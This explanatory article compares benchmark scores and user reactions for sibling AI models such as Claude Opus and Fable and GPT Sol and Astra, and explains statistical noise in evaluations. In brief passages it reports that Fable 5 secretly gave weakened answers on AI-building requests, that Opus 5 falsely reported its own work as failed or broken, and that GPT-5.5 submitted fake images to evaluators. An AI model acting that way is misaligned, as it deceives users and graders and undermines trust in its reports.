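# Why benchmark scores miss differences between closely related AI models, and how users judge them

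## What is a benchmark score, and what are sibling models?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, which researchers use to score and compare AI models. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, and customers use them to decide which model to pay for. Often customers are choosing between models from the same company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each sell several models at once, at different prices.

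Sibling models belong to the same family and are released close together by one company. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 about six weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 5 per unit of text. Siblings often get similar benchmark scores despite such price differences, but many people who have used both say they differ, especially on long tasks. How testers arrive at a score partly determines whether the scores miss something or the users are mistaken.

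### From a task to a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Some items are short questions with a single right answer, but many of the benchmarks companies quoted in 2026 consist of whole jobs, such as repairing a program or completing a business process. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes one item from Frontier-Bench, a benchmark of demanding technical tasks. The model gets a drawing of a machine part and must write code that rebuilds the part as a three-dimensional object in FreeCAD, a design program. The task is set up so that the model cannot look at the drawing directly.

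A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory while it works. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic describes this process for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and any relevant files, and sends them to the model as one request. A server splits the text into tokens, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next. Some of the tokens it produces form a tool call, a structured block that names an action such as reading or editing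 a file. The harness carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, and the loop continues until the model stops.

In a benchmark run, the text of the item takes the place of the user's message. For its own run of Frontier-Bench, Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent, an openly available harness for programming tasks. In the machine part task, Opus 5 wrote a program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels of the drawing, then built the part from them. Competing models in the same setup failed in all five attempts.

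A result depends on both the model and the harness, and harnesses vary a great deal in how much help they give. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

The grader, which can be a script, a person or another language model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the machine part, a script could measure the finished object against a reference copy. Work with no single right answer needs a looser method. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office and research work, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports each model's result both as a percentage on a rubric, which is a checklist of what good work must contain, and as an Elo rating, which is calculated from many head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Graders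 also differ in strictness. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the company Cognition, requires code to work and to meet the standards of a well-kept professional codebase, so a clumsy but working solution that would pass elsewhere can fail there.

Because a model picks its tokens partly by chance, two attempts at one item can end differently. Testers therefore repeat items. Anthropic ran each Frontier-Bench item five times and averaged the reward, which is the number the grader gives to an attempt. If the grader gives only 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is the item's pass rate. With *m* attempts at each of *n* items, and *k* successes on a particular item, the arithmetic is:

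pass rate of an item = *k* / *m*

benchmark score = sum of the *n* pass rates / *n*

Suppose a benchmark has four items, and a model attempts each one five times, solving them 5, 5, 3 and 0 times. The pass rates are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, so the score is 2.6 / 4, or 65%.

A composite index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists ten evaluations in version 4.3.2 of the index, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line), SciCode (scientific programming), CritPt (physics problems), AA-Omniscience (recall of facts, with a penalty for inventing them) and GDPval-AA (tasks from real occupations). Running all ten on Opus 5.5 took 260 million output tokens and cost about $8,700.

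The words "max with fallback" in that title name two settings. "Max" is an effort level, which controls how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer levels from low to max on their strongest models. At a higher level, the same model reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work. Companies also choose the default level, which can differ between siblings. In Anthropic's *Models overview* of November 2026, the default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a person who uses the defaults compares the two models at different effort levels.

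Fallback means passing a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. Anthropic flags requests using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. In most of its applications, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. A score for Fable can therefore include answers written by an Opus model, so fallback, like the effort setting, can change the score.

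### Why one company sells several models

Price and speed are the most obvious reasons. A model runs its entire computation for every token it writes, and a larger model has more to compute each time. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the company's model classes differ in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, how much it costs and how long it takes. They do not specialise in fields such as finance or science. A firm that answers thousands of customer messages has little use for a model that can work alone for days. Some customers have a cheaper model do the work and call on a more capable one to check its plan.

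Sibling models can also be the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells one model as both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Mythos has the safeguards lifted in some areas and is available only to approved organisations, at first mainly defenders against cyberattacks and providers of critical infrastructure. Fable keeps the safeguards on and is available to everyone. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. After sharp criticism from developers, Anthropic switched to an open refusal or a fallback with a notice.

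OpenAI also released its strongest model in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, then gave access to selected organisations before paying customers in general.

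Computing capacity and data rules also matter. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could easily serve, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only the first two weeks, then charge separately for it until it had enough capacity. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, but did not require this for Opus 5. That difference could decide the choice for some businesses before they compared the models' quality.

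### The Claude and GPT families

Anthropic's models range from Haiku, the cheapest and fastest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. Haiku suits simple work in bulk, such as sorting messages into categories. Anthropic recommends Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks and Opus for complex work that needs careful judgement. It reserves Fable, a different model from Opus, for the hardest and longest jobs. Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, so the two differ in what Anthropic permits.

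OpenAI's range has fewer names. OpenAI presents Astra as its model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work", in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). A much cheaper model, Luna, ranks below both.

Anthropic updates the tiers at different times, and version numbers are a poor guide to which models belong together. Fable 5 came first, on 9 June 2026, the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic then suspended access and later restored it. Its developer pages *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* date those two models to 24 July and 1 September. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks after Fable 5.1, at 40% of its price, as the journalist Carl Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out in November, according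 to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 therefore means comparing a newer model from the lower tier with an older one from the higher tier, whereas Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5.5 despite its lower number.

GPT-6.1 Sol can be dated only approximately. Franzen's price list of 22 September includes GPT-6 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 17 November Willison was treating 6.1 as the previous version. Astra seems to have skipped 6.1, since the earlier Astra model in Willison's comparison is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's price.

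| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | Axios, Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 / $25 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 / $50 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations first | $10 / $50 | Axios, OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 / $20 | Franzen |
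| GPT-6.1 Sol | probably between 22 September and 17 November | $2 / $10 | Willison |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | Franzen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | mid-November | $8 / $40 | Willison |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | mid-November | $2 / $10 | Willison |

Input tokens are what the harness sends to the model, and output tokens are what the model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 cost twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap in cost per finished job can be smaller, or even reversed, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Hallie writes that on hard tasks, a smaller model working near the limit of its ability can use up many attempts, while a larger one finishes in a few steps. On routine tasks, she adds, the larger model uses extra tokens on unnecessary checks.

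### What the companies disclose about the difference

Very little of the information that would explain differences between sibling models is public. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. (Parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers set during training that hold what a model has learned. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Anthropic calls Fable a larger model than Opus but gives no figure for either. It has also disclosed that it deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. OpenAI's short descriptions of Sol and Astra explain what each is for, but not how they differ internally. An outsider who finds that Fable handles a task better than Opus therefore cannot tell whether size, training data or training method is responsible.

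The companies do describe their models' character. Anthropic writes that larger models such as Fable tend to have "more wisdom, creativity, and writing skills" than models such as Opus with similar benchmark scores. Hallie compares Opus to an expert and Fable to a specialist who has seen problems that almost no one else has. Both statements come from the seller of the more expensive model, and Anthropic's captions label the accompanying curves as illustrations, not measurements. Anthropic's advice on which model to try first has also varied. *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most intelligent model on general sale and adjusting the effort setting to control cost. The *Models overview* of November 2026 recommends Opus 5.5 to undecided customers and suggests Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long autonomous work, or when the customer's own tests show Opus falling short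 even at higher effort.

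## Which siblings scored alike in 2026, and what did users say set them apart?

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the best-documented pair of siblings with similar scores and different reputations. When Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Opus 5 scored higher on several tests, but many people who used both still preferred Fable 5 for at least part of their work.

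### How Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored

Two accounts contain most of the published scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers the main independent tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews major AI releases in his newsletter, adds scores and a large collection of users' reactions in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*.

| Test | What it measures | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Source |
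|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | average of nine evaluations | 61 | 60 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| CursorBench 3.2 | programming with the coding tool Cursor | 70.0% | 70.5% | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| WeirdML | 17 unusual machine-learning tasks | 91.8% | 91.9% | Mowshowitz |
| GDPval-AA v2 | tasks from real occupations | 68% | 62% | Mowshowitz |
| AA-Briefcase | office and research work, as an Elo rating | 1720 | 1574 | Mowshowitz |
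| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | demanding technical tasks | highest of all models | lower | Anthropic |

The gaps on the Intelligence Index, CursorBench and WeirdML are one point or less, so they could be due to chance. Both models scored above 90% on WeirdML, which led Mowshowitz to think the benchmark was nearing saturation, the point at which its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

The gaps in the other three rows are larger, and all of them favour the cheaper model. On AA-Briefcase, the size of the lead becomes clearer as a share of wins in head-to-head comparisons. On the usual chess scale, a model with a lead of *d* Elo points can expect to win this share:

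expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Opus 5's 146-point lead over Fable 5 corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons between the two. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 more than doubled the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Opus 5's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns the rules of games it has never played. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the score of the second-placed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Familiarity with this type of game may explain part of that lead. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of similar games, and found no comparable jump. The model did well where it recognised the genre but struggled with the most novel game.

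Fable 5 led on some tests too. Vals AI, another independent tester, scored it slightly higher than Opus 5 on its composite index. A much bigger difference appeared in OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluation, in which a model must first find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. The evaluation compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was far worse at writing exploits, a difference that a test of the first step alone would have missed.

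Mythos 5's scores help to rule out fallback to weaker models as the reason Fable scored about the same as Opus. Mythos has fewer such interruptions, yet it also scored about the same as Opus 5 on some tests. Both scored 93% on the more robust part of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, and 73.1% on Toolathon-Verified, a test of how well models use software tools. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of professional tasks, Mythos led by 79.0% to 78.1%. On the mathematics benchmark RiemannBench, Mythos led by 63 to 60 without tools, but Opus 5 led by 79 to 72 with them.

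Opus 5's savings over Fable varied by test. On CursorBench, Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task and Fable cost $17.32. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 cost $2.03 and Fable cost $2.75. On Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench, where Fable scored slightly higher, Opus 5 saved only about 20% because it used considerably more tokens.

Despite these results, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, its report on testing before release, describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. That statement comes from an assessment of severe risks, where skill at cyberattacks and biological research matters a great deal, so it does not settle which model is better at office work.

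### What users said about the two models

Most of the reactions Mowshowitz gathered date from the first days after the release. They came from people who chose to post and who generally knew which model they were using, so they show what users noticed but not what share of all users agreed.

Many who preferred Fable described it as the broader model. A user named Sid called Opus 5 a "Good executor of tasks. Bad at creative vision." Another found it very strong but less general than Fable. Mowshowitz thought Opus 5 reasoned better about a contained problem than about a whole project. He recommended Fable for brainstorming, planning and directing other models, and Opus 5 as a subagent, a model that carries out one part of a job for another. One user called Opus 5 a great coder, but found that it kept busy without making progress when he put it in charge of other agents. He thought Fable had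 done an amazing job in that role.

Ethan Mollick, who had access to Opus 5 before its release, found that it could match or beat Fable on shorter tasks but was less ambitious on longer ones.

Users also complained that Opus 5 was confidently wrong. Max Weinbach wrote that it had followed his instructions correctly, then told him it had not, or that something was broken when it was working. He went back to GPT-5.6 Sol because he could not trust Opus 5's reports. Roger Brent compared its grasp of biology to a leading colleague's, but said it claimed knowledge it could not have.

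Test results give this complaint some support. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5, meaning it was more prone to present invented facts as true. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that it was also worse at recalling facts. But both weaknesses concern knowledge of the world, while Weinbach was complaining about false reports on work the model had just done, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other. Mowshowitz had a different experience when he used the models as editors. Sol often told him it was 99% confident of something clearly wrong, while Opus and Fable almost never did.

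Users felt most strongly about what the models were like to talk to. Emmett Shear wrote that talking to Opus made him angry and depressed, and that Fable was "still a breath of fresh air in comparison". Others objected to long, complicated sentences, stock phrases, repeated apologies and a habit of arguing with everything. One person joked that if a user agreed to Opus 5's suggestion of a blue dress instead of a red one, it would list the problems with blue. Mowshowitz found that unusually many people disliked talking to Opus 5. He thought Fable had many of the same habits but annoyed people much less. He enjoyed using Opus 5 himself, and suspected that the harness and how people addressed the model affected its behavior. A user who accessed Opus 5 through Anthropic's API rather than its apps called it friendly and relaxed.

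Users thought much better of the cheaper model, Opus 5, for programming. The developer Theo thought its code was slightly uglier than Fable's but more likely to be correct, and said it regularly caught things Fable had missed. Another user found it significantly better than Fable at laying out the connections on a circuit board, and put it at about 90% of Fable's level and twice the speed for everyday coding. The main complaints were that Opus 5 ignored some instructions and did things nobody had asked for. One programmer also used Fable to fix a hard problem that Opus 5 had failed to solve.

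Some people noticed little or no difference. David Jacobson wrote, "For coding, I don't notice a huge difference". Another user said he would struggle to tell the two models' messages apart without labels. Nikita Sokolsky switched to Opus 5 and wrote, "Don't really use Fable much anymore as a result." One person felt that Fable was smarter in general conversation but admitted that this was hard to separate from a placebo effect.

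Users sometimes changed their minds within days. Max Leander first called Opus 5 a step change for making games and video demonstrations, even compared with Fable. He later called it very unreliable and said it was good only for users who wanted to be impressed and did not need anything specific.

Users' verdicts on programming mostly agree with the benchmarks, in which Opus 5 matched or beat Fable on most coding tests. The hallucination figures partly support the complaints about errors. But none of the scores in the table measures how pleasant a model is to talk to or isolates the creative vision that Sid found missing.

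### When Anthropic recommends paying for Fable

In July, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5 had important limitations on long autonomous research tasks, and said Mythos 5 was the stronger model for biological research of that kind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, summarises later advice by Addy Osmani on Anthropic's developer blog. Osmani recommends starting most tasks with Opus 5.5 at medium effort and keeping Fable 5.2 for the most difficult technical work. By Mowshowitz's account, a customer considering Opus at maximum effort should probably switch to Fable, the bigger model, instead.

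Anthropic therefore bases the choice mainly on how hard the job is. That leaves out much of what users complained about in July, because irritating prose and confidently stated errors can spoil easy jobs too.

### Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1

In September the cheaper sibling, Claude Opus 5.5, moved clearly ahead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) placed it level with Fable 5.1 "on most work", but the published scores were better than that. *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports several of these scores, and the news site TechSpot gives Fable 5.1's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

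| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 58 | 53 | DoNews |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66.4% | 55.8% | DoNews, TechSpot |
| APEX-Agents | 73.5% | 68.6% | Mercor |
| Computer use | 81.8% | 80.7% | DoNews |
| Reading charts | 89.0% | 88.4% | DoNews |

The gaps between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in computer use and chart reading are about as small as those between Opus 5 and Fable 5. The Terminal-Bench gap is larger, at 10.6 points, and Fable's safeguards explain only part of it. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% there, five points above Fable 5.1 but well below Opus 5.5.

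Sonnet 5.5, an even cheaper sibling from the tier below Opus, came first on APEX-Agents with 75.5%, so the three newest Claude models on that leaderboard finished in reverse order of price. Mercor gives each score a margin of about five points in either direction, so the order of models with close scores is uncertain.

In each of three comparisons on the Intelligence Index, the newer model scored higher, whatever its price. Opus 5 narrowly passed Fable 5 in July. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* shows Fable 5.1 ahead by 53 to 51, and three weeks after Fable 5.1 appeared, Opus 5.5 overtook it. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, so scores are comparable only within one version. Opus 5's fall from 61 to 51 therefore does not mean that the model got worse.

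There is less evidence of what users thought of this pair. Mowshowitz wrote in November that before Fable 5.2, people with a very difficult or long task would have considered GPT-6 Astra. He did not mention Fable 5.1 as an option, which suggests that he had no special use for it in his work, despite its higher price.

### Fable 5.2 against Opus 5.5

Fable 5.2 put the more expensive tier back in front. According to Jeroen Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026), it beat Opus 5.5 on every test in Anthropic's launch table except one of the two AA-Briefcase scores. The margins varied greatly.

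Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on AA-Briefcase. Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements, but Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785. Under the Elo formula used in chess, Opus 5.5's expected win rate against Fable 5.2 is about 52%, compared with 70% for Opus 5 against Fable 5. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 also stayed slightly ahead on GDPval-AA.

Fable 5.2 had a modest lead on FrontierCode 2.0, which is strictly graded. Its best score was 49.1%, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3%, practically the same as Opus 5.5's best. Franzen gives the average cost of a task in that comparison as $6.72 for Fable 5.2 and $12.82 for Opus 5.5, even though Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token.

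The large gain came on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed it together. 凤凰网科技's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, describes how it works. The 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modelling, animation and data analysis. Each is a complete commission, with a client's brief, input files and a finished version by a professional. Half of the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The resulting score is the automation rate:

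automation rate = number of accepted projects / number of projects

Strict human judging matters because faults can be hard to see. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its result, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. The Center also tried AI judges, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but credited GPT-5.5 with almost three times its real success rate.

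The Fable and Opus lines had already scored far apart in an earlier round. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an automation rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50, because it cost more per token. Opus 4.8 was also an older model, so the result does not show how Fable 5 would have compared with Opus 5.

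Vonk reports a rise from 17.9% to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If Anthropic used all 240 projects, that means 99 acceptable deliveries instead of 43. Vonk does not name the model behind the lower figure, though his article mostly compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. He says only that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Fable 5.2, so the size of the gap between the siblings is less certain than the size of the rise. Anthropic made the measurements itself, possibly with a different harness from the Center's. Mowshowitz still considered the result enough to establish that Fable 5.2 could do important work that had previously been impossible.

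Simulated robotics scores rose similarly, from 27.6% to 64.9%. In Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5.2 was roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at discovering software vulnerabilities. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 an index score of 65, but on a new version of the index with different tests, so the difference from Opus 5.5's earlier 58 is not meaningful.

The lead was much harder to notice in ordinary use. Mowshowitz wrote that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He kept Opus 5.5 as his default and compared Fable 5.2 to a bazooka, a weapon for unusually hard targets. The models may also differ less in style than before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says testers found that the new models communicated more clearly than earlier versions of Fable and Mythos. These people were testing for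 the seller, but clearer writing would address one of users' complaints about Fable 5.

### GPT Sol and GPT Astra

OpenAI's siblings came just as close on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. This is roughly in line with Sol's price per token, which was a fifth of Astra's. As with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the cheaper model was also the newer one. A customer who looked only at the index would have had little reason to pay for Astra, which OpenAI recommends for the hardest projects.

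The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, scored higher than its predecessor, but Mowshowitz found that reactions to it were mostly negative. A test by the research organisation Epoch AI shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still disappoint at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from Epoch's staff. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores on Epoch's composite index, but none of the six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

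That result alone cannot explain the poor reception of GPT-6.2 Astra, because Fable 5.2 failed to meet the same standard and Mowshowitz still recommended it warmly for difficult work. Users must also have been responding to something else, such as the model's manner or price.

### Where scores and users' verdicts part

These cases fall into three different situations, which call for different explanations.

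Opus 5 and Fable 5 had nearly equal scores on the Intelligence Index, but users reported differences between them. The tests may have missed some of these differences, and users may have been mistaken about others. Opus 5's higher hallucination rate supports the complaints about its confident errors. Users also felt that Fable 5 was "smarter" in conversation, but there is no similar evidence for that.

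Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored differently, but a regular user of both felt little difference in most of his work. The benchmark may still be right, because someone who asks only for things both models can do won't see a gap on harder tasks. A freelance animator might notice within a day the jump in ability measured by the Remote Labor Index, while someone who mainly wants help with emails might never notice it.

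Users' judgments sometimes contradict benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on benchmarks but drew mostly negative reactions. Mowshowitz's comparisons of the Claude models as editors showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In July he ranked Fable 5 above Opus 5, although Opus 5 was a point ahead on the Intelligence Index. By November he found Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 led on almost every test in Anthropic's table. Most likely, editing a newsletter requires abilities that count for little in those scores. If so, a different mix of tests could reverse the ranking without any change in the models.

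## When is a gap of one or two points more than chance?

Opus 5's one-point lead over Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index might have disappeared or reversed with slightly different questions or on a second run. Testers can calculate how far a score is likely to move by chance, but most don't publish the figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

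Benchmark scores vary by chance with the choice of items, randomness in the model's answers and, when the model works as an agent, the computers it works on.

### Which items the test contains

The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have chosen. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each would give the same answers if it took the test again. But a new set of 100 similar questions would typically move either score by about five points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

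Leaving out some of a test's problems can also shift a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

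### How much two runs of one model differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. (Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. At zero, it should never do so.) Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

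Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a single changed token can change the course of a long task. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a small change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read the code more carefully and succeeded.

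Results on individual items are especially unstable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web development, compares a model working alone with the same model receiving feedback from a simulated user. The feedback starts only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in both conditions should match. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks changed. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total, but on one small project the score still fell from 60% to 25%.

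The size of this variation depends on the models and tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a constant and advises testers to measure the spread in their own set-up. It also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

### What the machine allows

In 2026, Anthropic measured how the computers running a benchmark affect the score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness and tasks but six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

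Under the strictest setting, the system killed any program that briefly exceeded its resource allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons, compared with 0.5% without limits. Preventing these crashes explained little of the gain in score. Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level barely changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model began to succeed with methods that needed the extra resources. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large collection of standard packages and, under tight limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which took very little memory.

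The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Repeating a run does not average this error out, because a machine with too few resources lowers the model's score every time. Testing both models on identical machines removes much of the problem, but one may still need more resources than the other. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes ran out of time, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. For version 4.0, the benchmark's makers used Anthropic's method to find limits loose enough not to affect scores, and gave the model eight hours for every task. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless testers have documented and matched the set-ups.

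### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score or in a difference between scores. Statisticians have used the formulas for a long time. Anthropic's Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for tests of language models, treating the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model attempts each of *n* items once and passes a share *p* of them, then:

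standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true pass rate.

A sibling with 81% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.75 points. If the two models took separate tests, the errors combine like this:

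standard error of the difference = √(1.79² + 1.75²) ≈ 2.5 points

The one-point gap is less than half a standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a gap of almost 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems that each appear in several languages, making 2,500 items. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German as well, so the test provides less information than 2,500 separate problems would. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic models, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, it tripled.

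### Comparing siblings item by item

Siblings usually take the same test, which makes a more precise comparison possible. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so an unlucky selection of hard items lowers both scores. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each item, which removes much of this shared luck. Suppose the models with 80% and 81% produced these results on the 500 items:

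| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 383 | 17 |
| First model fails | 22 | 78 |

The models disagree on 39 items. The second model wins 22 of those and loses 17, a net gain of 5 items, or one point. The standard error now depends mainly on how often they disagree:

gap = (22 − 17) / 500 = 0.01

variance of the item differences = 39 / 500 − 0.01² = 0.0779

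standard error of the gap = √(0.0779 / 500) ≈ 0.0125

Pairing has halved the standard error to 1.25 points, but the gap is still only 0.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +3.4 points. If a fair coin decided each of the 39 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 17 would occur slightly more than half the time. For the result to be significant, the second model would have to win about 27 of the 39 disagreements, a lead of three points.

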